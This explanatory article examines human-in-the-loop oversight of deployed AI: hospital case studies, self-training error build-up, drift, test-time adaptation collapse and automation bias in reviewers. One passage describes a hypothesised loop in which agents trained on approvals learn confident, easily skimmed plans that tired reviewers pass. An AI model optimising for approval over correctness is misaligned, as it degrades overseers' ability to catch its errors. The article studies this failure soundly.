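# The assumption of a human in the loop, and what happens when it fails after deployment

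## What people in the loop are assumed to do

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before an AI system's output takes effect, or before the system's model changes. The model, which a computer builds from examples, turns an input such as a scan into an output such as a warning. AI systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people, and a common response is to put a person in the loop. Hospitals, public agencies and software companies run systems whose designers expected a doctor, a caseworker or an engineer to keep checking and correcting them after release.

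A looser arrangement, "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in. When the human is "out of the loop", the system acts with nobody ready to stop it. Bonnie Docherty set out these three classes for weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, based on whether a human must start the weapon's action, can abort it, or has no part in it. The same terms are now used for many kinds of software.

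### A bleed detector in Oslo

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that depends on people at almost every step. VIOLA-AI checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. From June to August 2024 it ran at two sites in Oslo on 2,167 patients with a suspected head injury or stroke, 154 of whom had a bleed. The model took about three minutes to return a result, and radiologists signed their reports an average of 35 minutes after the scan. The output carried a Norwegian label meaning "not approved for clinical use", so the radiologist's report remained the diagnosis.

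| What has to happen | Who does it | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Send the scan from the hospital's image archive to the AI platform | Radiographer or radiologist | Today's patient and later training |
| Read the scan and sign the report | Radiologist | Today's patient |
| Mark false alarms and missed bleeds, and redraw wrong outlines | Radiologist | Later training |
| Add the corrected scans to the training data, retrain, adjust the alarm threshold | Engineers | Later patients |
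| Compare versions on scans kept out of training and install the best one | Engineers | Later patients |

The first problem arose at the step in the table's first row, where staff had to send scans to the model. The team had deliberately given this step to a person, to keep unsuitable images and the wrong patients out of the data. Staff had information material and supported the project, but many scans stayed in the archive because of what the team calls communication gaps. Staff sent them later, so the model analysed them all, but some results came too late to help anyone read the scan.

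The corrections seem to have improved the model. Radiologists corrected 40 scans with bleeds, engineers retrained the model on them, and its sensitivity (the share of real bleeds that it flags) rose from 83.1% to 90.3% on scans from the trial. Liu and colleagues credit radiologists' feedback with the whole improvement since the first version (79.2%), but part of it came from the public data and older hospital scans used for the second version. The later gain is also uncertain, because the test contained 154 bleeds, the same number as the entire trial, and so may have included some of the 40 corrected scans. On a separate set of scans, the retraining raised sensitivity from 98.6% to 100% but lowered specificity (the share of bleed-free scans that the model passes as clear) from 94% to 90%. In this design, the people who choose which version to install have to decide whether that is a good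 trade.

### Two loops

The Oslo radiologists were working in two loops. In the decision loop, people review the model's outputs and act on them. In the learning loop, data and corrections change the model. A radiologist who spots a bleed the model missed and writes it in the report protects the current patient. Marking the same error for retraining protects only later patients, and only if engineers use the correction and install the new version.

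*Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), separates the person who controls which state of a model goes into clinical use from the person who controls the device during use. A system can have one without the other. For example, a device that changes continuously may have nobody controlling which state goes into use, but still have a clinician with an override or an emergency stop. RAPS counts that clinician as a human in the loop, though strictly the clinician is on the loop, because the device acts first.

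The reverse also occurs. *Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine* sets out a plan for a model to read each referral and pick the most probable procedure for scheduling. In the initial phase, nurse practitioners or physician assistants review every recommendation. Under full automation, they would see only the cases in which the leading options have nearly equal probabilities. Nobody would then be in the decision loop for clear-cut referrals, although engineers would remain in the learning loop, with retraining every six months. This rule would catch cases in which the model is unsure but miss those in which it is confident and wrong. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts the belief that systems will hand unusual cases to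 a person among the flawed assumptions about oversight.

Sometimes one action serves both loops. *An agentic AI- and n8n automation-powered maternal care framework* proposes e-mail alerts with buttons such as "Acknowledge" and "False Alarm". The doctor's click answers the alert, and the software also records it as the correct label for that patient, for later learning. The design is meant to spare doctors a separate labelling task. But a doctor who carelessly clicks "False Alarm" on a real warning dismisses it and also teaches the model that it was wrong.

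A learning loop runs after release only in adaptive systems, whose models keep changing. In a locked system the model stays fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. VIOLA-AI was adaptive in steps, since each version stayed fixed until engineers installed the next. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* presents the Oslo platform as an example of continuous learning and discourages retraining models in health care without human supervision.

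A locked model still needs engineers, because its input data can change. This is one form of drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in what the right answer is. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, where a model called CHARTwatch estimates which patients on a general medical ward are likely to die or need intensive care. While the team was testing the model on live data, before any clinician relied on it, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The new test used a different scale. The engineers noticed and rescaled the results before they reached the model.

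### The word "semi-supervised"

People often describe systems like these as semi-supervised, a word with two meanings. In machine learning, "supervision" refers to labels, the correct answers for training examples. Semi-supervised learning means training on a few examples labelled by people and many unlabelled ones. In self-training, the oldest method, engineers train a model on the labelled examples, use it to predict labels for the others, add its most confident predictions (called pseudo-labels) to the training set, and repeat. Semi-supervised learning doesn't require anyone to watch the system at work.

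"Semi-supervised" is also used loosely to describe a system that people partly supervise while it runs. VIOLA-AI is semi-supervised only in this loose sense. By the paper's counts, its third version learned from 498 scans with bleeds, which were labelled as in ordinary supervised learning. The difference matters to anyone buying or approving a system, because a product can be semi-supervised in the technical sense and have no human supervisor.

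### Engineer, operator, institution

Three parties share the work. The engineer builds and changes the model and keeps it supplied with data. The operator, who may be a radiologist, a nurse or a caseworker, sees individual outputs and acts on them. The institution approves the system for use, staffs the other two roles and sets the rules they work under. EDPS divides responsibility in a similar way between providers, deployers and operators.

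All three are easy to see at St. Michael's. The software runs every hour and e-mails the project team if a script fails. When it rates a patient as high risk, it sends a message to phones that doctors and the charge nurse carry, with a link to the steps to take, including measuring the patient's vital signs every four hours. A committee of doctors, nurses, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist reviewed performance weekly at first, then monthly once the system had settled. They also limited how often the phones go off by having the system wait 48 hours after an alert before sending another about the same patient. With the sepsis model in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a nurse protects doctors' attention by screening the alerts and making a phone call.

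The boundaries between the roles can shift. RAPS describes a hospital that starts recording two more blood values and uses them to retrain its own copy of a sepsis model. The manufacturer stays responsible for the device as long as the hospital follows the manufacturer's plan for changes, but if the hospital goes beyond the plan, it takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities.

People in the loop may also correct their own work in response to a model's output. In *Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network*, doctors re-examined the images on which a model disagreed with their labels, and found that the model was sometimes right. They corrected their labels, engineers tuned and retrained the model, and the process settled after five rounds. Each round took the doctors minutes and the engineers sometimes days, and the whole process took a few months. This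 division of labour is workable during development, when the engineers are available and the project is their job, but both conditions can cease to hold after release.

### Where the idea comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the expectation that one person can do all this to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does by monitoring the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, the person gives feedback that trains the model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three roles now fall to the users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and that these users bear almost the entire burden of oversight.

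The three jobs have different requirements. A pilot has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. Someone who authorises a strike needs the information and the standing to refuse at one particular moment. A labeller needs to be consistent, and can usually take breaks. Success at one job is therefore weak evidence about another. The Oslo trial measured how much the model improved when radiologists taught it, but not how often they caught its errors while patients were waiting, which is the job that safety arguments usually rely on.

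### The assumption as a chain

Take an error that will harm somebody unless a person stops it. That person has to look at the output, see that it is wrong, do something about it, and do it soon enough. The chance that all four happen is a product:

P(harm averted) = P(output reviewed) × P(error noticed, if reviewed) × P(reviewer acts, if noticed) × P(action is in time)

The last factor applies to cases where the reviewer has acted. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

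In a made-up example, people review 90% of harmful errors, notice 70% of those they review, act on 90% of those they notice, and stop 80% of those they act on. Out of 1,000 harmful errors, they review 900, notice 630, act on 567 and stop about 454. More than half get through, although people don't do especially badly at any step. Reviewing every output would raise the share stopped from about 45% to only 50%, while noticing 90% of reviewed errors instead of 70% would raise it to 58%. To stop 90% of errors, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 97% of the time.

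EDPS gives four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues, which cover much of the same ground. Operators need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Information matters mainly for noticing, while the means and agency matter mainly for acting. Intentions matter throughout, because a reviewer who wants only to clear the queue may never really look. EDPS treats time separately, as something the organisation must provide. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a related distinction between control, which combines observation with the capacity for direct action, and oversight, which is indirect observation that may or may not lead to intervention. A person with oversight in that narrow sense can complete the first two links and be unable to complete the third.

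Hospital alert systems don't always alert staff to patients who get worse, and staff don't always follow up as expected on the alerts they get. In Toronto, more than four in ten of the patients who died or went to intensive care had never been rated high risk, the category that triggers a phone alert, though nearly all of these had been rated medium risk, which doctors could see on a list. In the first months, staff followed alerts with the expected vital-sign checks in 65% of cases on average. This is a rough measure of whether staff acted, because it combines doctors' orders with nurses' measurements, and it doesn't show whether the alerts were right.

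An alert can come too late to affect the reviewer's decision. Clinicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) described sepsis alerts that arrived after they had made the diagnosis and begun ordering antibiotics. Hospital policy still required them to confirm that they had acted or give a written reason for dismissing the alert. Such a hospital's records would show a high rate of review, even though the reviews prevented little harm. Review can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag.

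A system may run for years after approval, and the assumption requires the four values to hold throughout. If each fell by a twentieth of its level every year, their product would drop from 0.45 to about 0.25 in three years. The Oslo team limited its trial to three months, partly to avoid overwhelming the staff who had volunteered to send scans. That was sensible for a trial, but a permanent service doesn't have that option. Decline isn't inevitable, though. In Toronto, the rate of follow-up checks rose from 65% in the first months to 74% more than a year later, on a ward where every new nurse and about 100 resident doctors a year received training on the system.

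## How learning systems depend on human correction

If a doctor overlooks a model's mistake, the mistake can enter the training data, and the next version of the model may repeat it for many other patients. How far the mistake spreads depends on where the system gets its labels and whether a person looks at them before engineers retrain the model.

### Self-training step by step

In self-training, a model's most confident predictions become pseudo-labels for the next round of training. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans labelled by radiologists and 50,000 unlabelled ones. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer for each unlabelled scan, such as 97% for "bleed" and 3% for "no bleed". Engineers keep as pseudo-labels the answers whose probability reaches a chosen threshold, so most of the labels can come from the model.

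Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, run the labelling, the filtering and the retraining continually within one training process. At each step, the software takes 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. It alters each unlabelled image lightly, by shifting or flipping it, and computes the model's prediction. If the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. The software then distorts the same image heavily and trains the model to give the same answer again. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

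loss = ℓₛ + λℓᵤ

ℓₛ = (1/B) Σ H(p_b, p(y | α(x_b)))

ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σ 1[max(q_b) ≥ τ] · H(q̂_b, p(y | A(u_b)))

The first part, ℓₛ, covers the B labelled images. x_b is an image, p_b is the label a person gave it, α is the light alteration and p(y | …) is the model's prediction. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the label falls. The second part, ℓᵤ, covers the μB unlabelled images. For an image u_b, q_b is the prediction after light alteration, q̂_b is the most probable label in that prediction, and A is the heavy distortion. The bracket equals 1 if the highest probability in q_b reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so images below the threshold add nothing. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

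If the model gives "cat" a probability of 97% on the lightly altered image and 50% on the distorted one, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The penalty would be the same if the picture showed a dog, because ℓᵤ does not use the true label.

The method gets a lot out of a few labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its error with 250 labels was about 5%, compared with about 40% for a model trained on the 250 labels alone. The threshold trades the number of pseudo-labels against their quality, as one set of runs with 250 labels shows:

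| Confidence threshold | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Even at a confidence threshold of 0.95, about 35 in every 1,000 accepted labels were wrong. Sohn and colleagues could count the errors because people had labelled the whole collection, and the team had only hidden those labels from the model. An organisation that runs self-training on new cases cannot estimate its error rate unless somebody labels a sample of them.

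### Asking a person about chosen cases

In active learning, the software picks out the cases whose labels would help training most, often those on which the model is least certain, and people label them. Engineers can combine this with self-training, so that people label some cases and the model assigns pseudo-labels to the rest. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) takes this approach and finds that wrong pseudo-labels do more harm when there are fewer human labels. Much of the harm seems to arise early in training, so good labels help most at the start.

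The most uncertain cases aren't always the best ones to label. Sohn and colleagues also trained models on just ten labelled images, one per class. Median accuracy was 78% when the images were highly typical and 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers. This wasn't a practical way to choose images, because the team ranked them using models that had seen every label. But it shows how much can depend on which few images people label.

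Self-training and active learning can both miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Such a case passes the self-training threshold, and active learning doesn't send it to a person because it selects only uncertain cases. The plan for pain-clinic referrals, in which staff would eventually see only the close calls, has the same weakness. To catch these errors, people have to label some cases chosen at random, including ones that look easy. Active learning also needs someone available to label the cases it selects.

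### Where a person can check the loop

People can check the labels, the data, the updated model and the decision to release it. Checking labels catches wrong answers, as when doctors re-examined bone marrow images where a model disagreed with them. Checking the data catches faults that correct labels don't reveal, as when troponin results in Toronto arrived on a new scale. Comparing the updated model with the old one on cases kept out of training shows whether retraining made it worse. Release needs a separate decision because an update can improve a model in one respect and worsen it in another. Retraining VIOLA-AI, for example, raised its sensitivity but lowered its specificity.

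Comparing versions of a model works only if people labelled the test cases. If the old version labelled them, a new version that repeats all the old version's errors gets a perfect score.

RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* describes three arrangements for devices that learn, which differ in who makes these checks:

- The manufacturer retrains the model at its own site, examines the changes and releases a locked update.
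- A local copy learns in the background from data at the place of use. A clinician, a service engineer or the patient examines each new state before putting it into use, and can return to an earlier state or to the factory settings.
- The device learns in the field, within limits set by the manufacturer, and neither the manufacturer nor the user has to do anything.

An example of field learning is software that calculates medication doses for a patient with Parkinson's disease and keeps adapting as symptoms change. The patient may still be able to choose a lower dose on a particular day, accepting more tremor for clearer thinking, but doesn't check what the model has learned.

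### What builds up when correction stops

Once a wrong pseudo-label is in the training set, training tends to make the model more confident in it, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Plain pseudo-labelling gave an error of 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for a model trained on the labelled images alone, so adding the unlabelled images may have increased the error. The comparison is rough, because the labels-only model had a stronger training recipe and the team tested it on different images.

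Part of the trouble was that the team trained in batches of 100 images, of which on average only about one had been labelled by a person. The other 99 reinforced the model's own earlier answers. When the team put at least 16 labelled images in every batch, by repeating the same 500 more often, the error fell to 35.1%. The team also tried mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels and so makes it less certain of its answers. Mixup alone cut the error to 32.1%, and the two remedies together cut it to 13.7%. With 4,000 labels, the error was lower to begin with, at 11.4% using neither remedy, and fell to 6.9% using both.

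The model also assigned much higher confidence to its wrong answers as training went on. A confidence threshold therefore filters out fewer of them as the bias grows.

These experiments used a fixed set of images. In a deployed system new cases keep arriving, and if people stop labelling them, the share of training labels that come from humans shrinks. In a set with 5,000 human labels and 5,000 pseudo-labels, that share is half, but after another 90,000 pseudo-labels it is 5%. Engineers can give the old labels more weight, as Arazo and colleagues did, but those labels contain no information about what has changed since.

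Some systems get their labels from later events instead of human reviewers. A bank learns whether a borrower repays, and a hospital learns whether a biopsy shows cancer. But the bank gets no such label for applicants it turned down, and the hospital gets none for patients it didn't biopsy. This is known as the selective labels problem. If a model made those decisions, it also determined which outcomes are available for its own retraining.

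In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 100 people, 80 of them correctly, and only those 100 get a confirmatory test. The records show 80 cases found and none missed, because the other 20 sick patients have no result or are recorded as healthy. If engineers treat those 20 as healthy, retraining teaches the model that patients like them are well. Testing a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients would be much better than testing none, since it would find two of the missed cases on average, but about one time in eight it would find none.

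Engineers can notice some drift without labels because the inputs look different. But if the inputs look the same and the right answer has changed, they need fresh labels to notice the drift. For example, a clinic may change its rules on who should see a specialist but keep receiving the same kinds of referral letter.

### How fast errors can grow

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied drift using a century of American high-school portraits. They trained a model to classify students as male or female using labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs, in which the model labelled them itself and retrained on those labels, raised this to 77%. Gradual self-training, which repeats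 that process on successive batches of photographs in time order, reached 84% without any new human labels.

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from each step:

new loss ≤ β × old loss + α* + sampling error, where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

The loss here is a number between 0 and 1 that is never smaller than the error rate. The distance ρ is how far the examples of a class can move in one step, and 1/R is the margin, the gap that training tries to keep between the examples and the boundary separating the classes. The result holds only if ρ is smaller than the margin. The term α* is the loss of the best possible classifier of the same type on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of unlabelled examples grows. Applying the limit again and again gives, for a starting loss α₀ and T steps:

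final loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (α₀ + sampling error)

Since β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles with every step. With a starting loss of 1% and unlimited data, the bound is at least 64% after five steps. After six steps, it exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out.

Bounds like this are often too pessimistic, but Kumar and colleagues constructed examples in which the loss does grow exponentially. It doubles about every two steps until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the data don't drift, the loss after T steps is at most T + 1 times the original. Self-training can still do harm in that case. In one of the paper's examples, it doubles the loss, which would not have changed if the model had been left alone.

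Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that adds errors instead of multiplying them:

final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the error on the original data and Δ is the average distance the data move per step. O means "up to a constant factor", and Õ also leaves out logarithms. Under the proof's assumptions, a classifier's error on two sets of data can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Retraining on pseudo-labels then adds to the existing error without multiplying it, and the amount added depends on that distance and the sample size. The two results need not conflict, because the data keep moving in Kumar and colleagues' bad examples, and the newer bound rises with that movement.

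Splitting the same change into more steps makes each step easier, but every step adds some estimation error, so there is a best number of steps. On four datasets, including the portraits, Wang and colleagues found that the error first fell and then rose as they added steps.

The data in these experiments shift between a fixed start and a fixed end. A deployed system has no final step, and both bounds keep rising as long as its data keep drifting, so neither guarantees that a model can stay accurate for years on pseudo-labels alone.

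### When self-training works without people

Self-training can sometimes work without fresh labels for as long as the drift lasts. Kumar and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. If the first classifier is close to the best one, the clouds move slowly compared with the distance between them, and unlabelled data is unlimited, gradual self-training recovers the best classifier at every step, so no error builds up.

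The training method also matters. A model's predictions already match the labels it has just produced, so retraining on those labels may change nothing. Regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its data too exactly or too confidently, pushes the model to change. On images of handwritten digits that gradually rotate, accuracy was 88% with regularisation and 46% without it. Turning each prediction into a definite label also helped. Arazo and colleagues, whose data did not drift, got better results by keeping the probabilities, so definite labels may not help in every setting.

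The drift also has to be gradual for each example, not just on average. When the digits turned little by little up to 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached 88% accuracy, against 32% for the original model. When the data instead contained only digits that were nearly upright or turned by almost 60 degrees, and the share of turned ones rose slowly, accuracy was 33.5%, hardly better than without self-training. A hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time could produce the second pattern. The average scan would change slowly, but every scan from a new machine could differ sharply from the old ones.

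Engineers can check for such jumps in unlabelled data, but checking whether the model is still close to the best one is much harder without labels. Even a system that meets the conditions therefore needs someone to label a sample now and then to confirm that it still meets them.

### Collapse in long runs

Test-time adaptation is the form of self-training furthest from human control, because it updates a model without labels, on the cases the model is processing. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts the model so that its predictions become more confident. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested Tent and other methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. In each stream, the damage to the images slowly changes from one kind to another, such as from noise to blur.

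On the easiest streams, a model that never adapted classified 34.1% of the images correctly, while one using Tent averaged 3.9%. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than the unadapted model, and the exception, EATA, also did worse on a different type of network.

Some of these failures did not appear in the shorter test. A method called ETA looked stable there, with 43.8% accuracy against 18.0% for the unadapted model, but it averaged 1.1% on the medium-difficulty version of the longer test. A trial before approval can mislead in the same way if it ends before errors build up.

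Press and colleagues found that a crude remedy worked best, which was to restore the original model after every 1,000 updates. This gave 49.3% accuracy on the easiest streams. The resets need no human intervention, but they still depend on earlier human work because the original model learned from human labels. They also suit this test, in which the pictures get noisier but their correct labels stay the same. If the correct labels changed, a reset would bring back an outdated model.

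Newer research seeks better ways to keep a model from degrading as it adapts. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how a collapsing model gives the same few answers to every input. Their method resets only parts of the model, and only when collapse seems likely, because full resets on a fixed schedule also erase useful learning. Other methods use a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of the model that guides the updates. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that errors still accumulate over long runs with this approach. A teacher that never changes often prevents collapse, though the model may adapt more slowly.

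The problem also affects language tasks. In *CTTA-T* (2025), all the existing adaptation methods collapsed on the harder tasks because of wrong pseudo-labels. The paper's own method stayed stable or declined slightly, though this result would be more convincing from an independent team.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), by contrast, finds no collapse in three methods, including Tent, over 256 batches of images. Tent even improved from 74.4% to 76.4% on a type of noise that came back later in the run. But the run was short. Each stream in Press and colleagues' test has about 117,000 batches, and their remedy would still be far from its first reset at batch 256.

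### Training on a model's own output

A related dispute concerns generated text and images, which can end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a language model on text from the previous one. Quality fell over the generations, and their analysis suggests that rare content disappears first. The decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

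Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally discard their old data. In a simple linear model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation trains only on the output of the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the new output is added to all the earlier data. Their experiments with language models and image generators gave similar results.

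Both papers find that keeping the original data helps, and they disagree mainly about which practice is realistic. A deployed system should therefore keep the human-labelled cases in its training set, to limit the errors the model picks up by copying itself. These findings don't address drift, because the right answers stayed the same throughout the experiments.

### A simple model of correction

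Some arithmetic shows how drift and human correction balance. Let e(t) be the share of cases that a system gets wrong after round t. In each round drift adds a share d of new errors, and people then remove a fraction c of all the errors, old and new:

e(t+1) = (1 − c)(e(t) + d)

The error stops changing when e = (1 − c)(e + d), which gives e = (1 − c)d/c. If drift adds two percentage points a round (d = 0.02), the results are:

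| Fraction of errors removed each round (c) | Error the system settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 38% |
| 0 | never settles, rises by two points a round |

The fraction c plays a similar role to the chain of probabilities for the decision loop. If people review a fifth of the cases and notice half of the errors in them, and engineers fix everything they report, c is 0.1.

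At first, weak correction is hard to distinguish from no correction. Suppose a system has settled at a 2% error rate with c = 0.5, and then the team moves to other work and c drops to 0.1. The error rate rises to 3.6% after one round, 8.6% after five and 12.4% after ten. With no correction, it would be 4% after one round, too close to 3.6% to tell apart on a modest sample of cases. By the time the difference is obvious, the system has been weakly corrected for a while.

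This model is greatly simplified. All errors are treated as equally easy to find, although people probably remove the obvious ones and miss those made with high confidence. Every correction is treated as right and as fixing exactly one error, although real retraining can fix many similar errors at once or create new ones. Drift may come in bursts, and self-training may undo part of it. The fraction c is fixed, although people may look harder when errors become common and less hard when they are rare.

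The most important omission is that errors can breed. Suppose that retraining on pseudo-labels increases the existing errors by a fraction g in each round:

e(t+1) = (1 − c)((1 + g)e(t) + d)

The error now settles only if (1 − c)(1 + g) is less than 1, so c must be greater than g/(1 + g). With g = 0.2, people have to remove more than about 17% of the errors in every round. At c = 0.5, the error settles at 2.5%, not much worse than before. At c = 0.1, where it previously settled at a high 18%, it now keeps growing until the model is useless. The value of g is invented, and the experiments above suggest that it varies a lot with the training method. But if errors lead to new ones at all, the system stabilises only when people remove more than a minimum share of errors in each round.

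### Careless approvals as training data

An error that people miss stays uncorrected, but a careless review can do more damage by adding a false label. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can happen with AI agents. Developers commonly train the language models behind agents on human feedback, and they often judge agents in use by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because the explanation reads well, when an alert reviewer might have studied the plan and refused it.

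If every approval counts as a success, training favours whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are quick to skim. These make the next review harder to do well, which leads to more careless approvals. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they train for approval as a stand-in for correct work.

In another invented example, an agent proposes 100 plans, 20 of them flawed. An attentive reviewer rejects 16 of the flawed plans and approves the other 84, so about 5% of the approved plans are flawed. A tired reviewer rejects only 4 of the flawed plans and approves the other 96, so about 17% of the approved plans are flawed. The approval rate rises from 84% to 96%, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

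Developers could avoid relying on tired reviewers by taking the ratings from another model. Mitchell and colleagues note that cost is already pushing the industry toward this. But it removes people from the learning loop and exposes the system to the same risks as self-training.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the approval loop as potential and report no measurement of it. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily, which supports one part of the loop. For systems in use, they propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. A direct test would train one copy of an agent on all approvals and another only on approvals from reviewers who had caught deliberately planted errors. New reviewers would check work from both copies without knowing which had produced it, and the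 researchers would count the errors they missed.

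## Why reviewers miss errors in systems that usually work

Even rested and motivated reviewers miss errors when a system is nearly always right. Psychologists noticed this in people who supervised power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, decades before hospitals and offices used machine learning.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The best-known account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Someone also has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

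Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching the controller may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

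Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, and newcomers may never acquire it, because people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

People are bad at watching, even though it looks easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites the vigilance experiments of Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a moving pointer for an occasional double jump. She concludes that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event beyond about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic controls can also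 hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

A company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the person can't follow every step at the computer's speed and may have no better standard for judging the result.

Her remedies include having operators control the process by hand for a short period every shift or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. She ends with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

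*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies, and parts of its argument apply to AI better than others. The argument about fading skill applies more strongly when the model takes over the routine cases, as in the plan for pain-clinic referrals. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the model's answer still practises reading scans.

### Complacency and automation bias

Later research separated several ways supervision fails. One is complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their attention goes to the work the machine isn't doing. For example, a nurse with four patients will tend to watch the patients rather than a screen that has been right all week.

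Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook problems the software didn't flag (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Adding a second reviewer may not help much, because people who share a task often each check less.

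Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Volunteers ran a simulated process with a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Both failures made the volunteers less accurate. People who get no advice at least know they have to think for themselves, and the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one.

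A person who is paying attention again may still not know what is going on. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who studied pilots, defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and neither does a doctor responding to an alert about an unfamiliar patient.

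Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider that result conclusive.

### Why a sensible reviewer flags less

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains how reviewers can miss more errors without becoming lazy or less able.

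Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer flags 7 of the 10 errors and about 50 of the 990 correct outputs, so about 12% of the flags are right. If the system improves until only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, the 1,000 outputs contain one error. The reviewer has a 70% chance of catching it and still flags about 50 correct outputs, so only about 1.4% of the flags are right.

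Most people would respond by flagging less, and the theory says how much less. Let x be how suspicious an output looks, e the share of outputs that are wrong, C_F the cost of a false flag and C_M the cost of a missed error. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the output pass is at least as high as the expected cost of flagging it:

P(wrong | x) × C_M ≥ P(correct | x) × C_F

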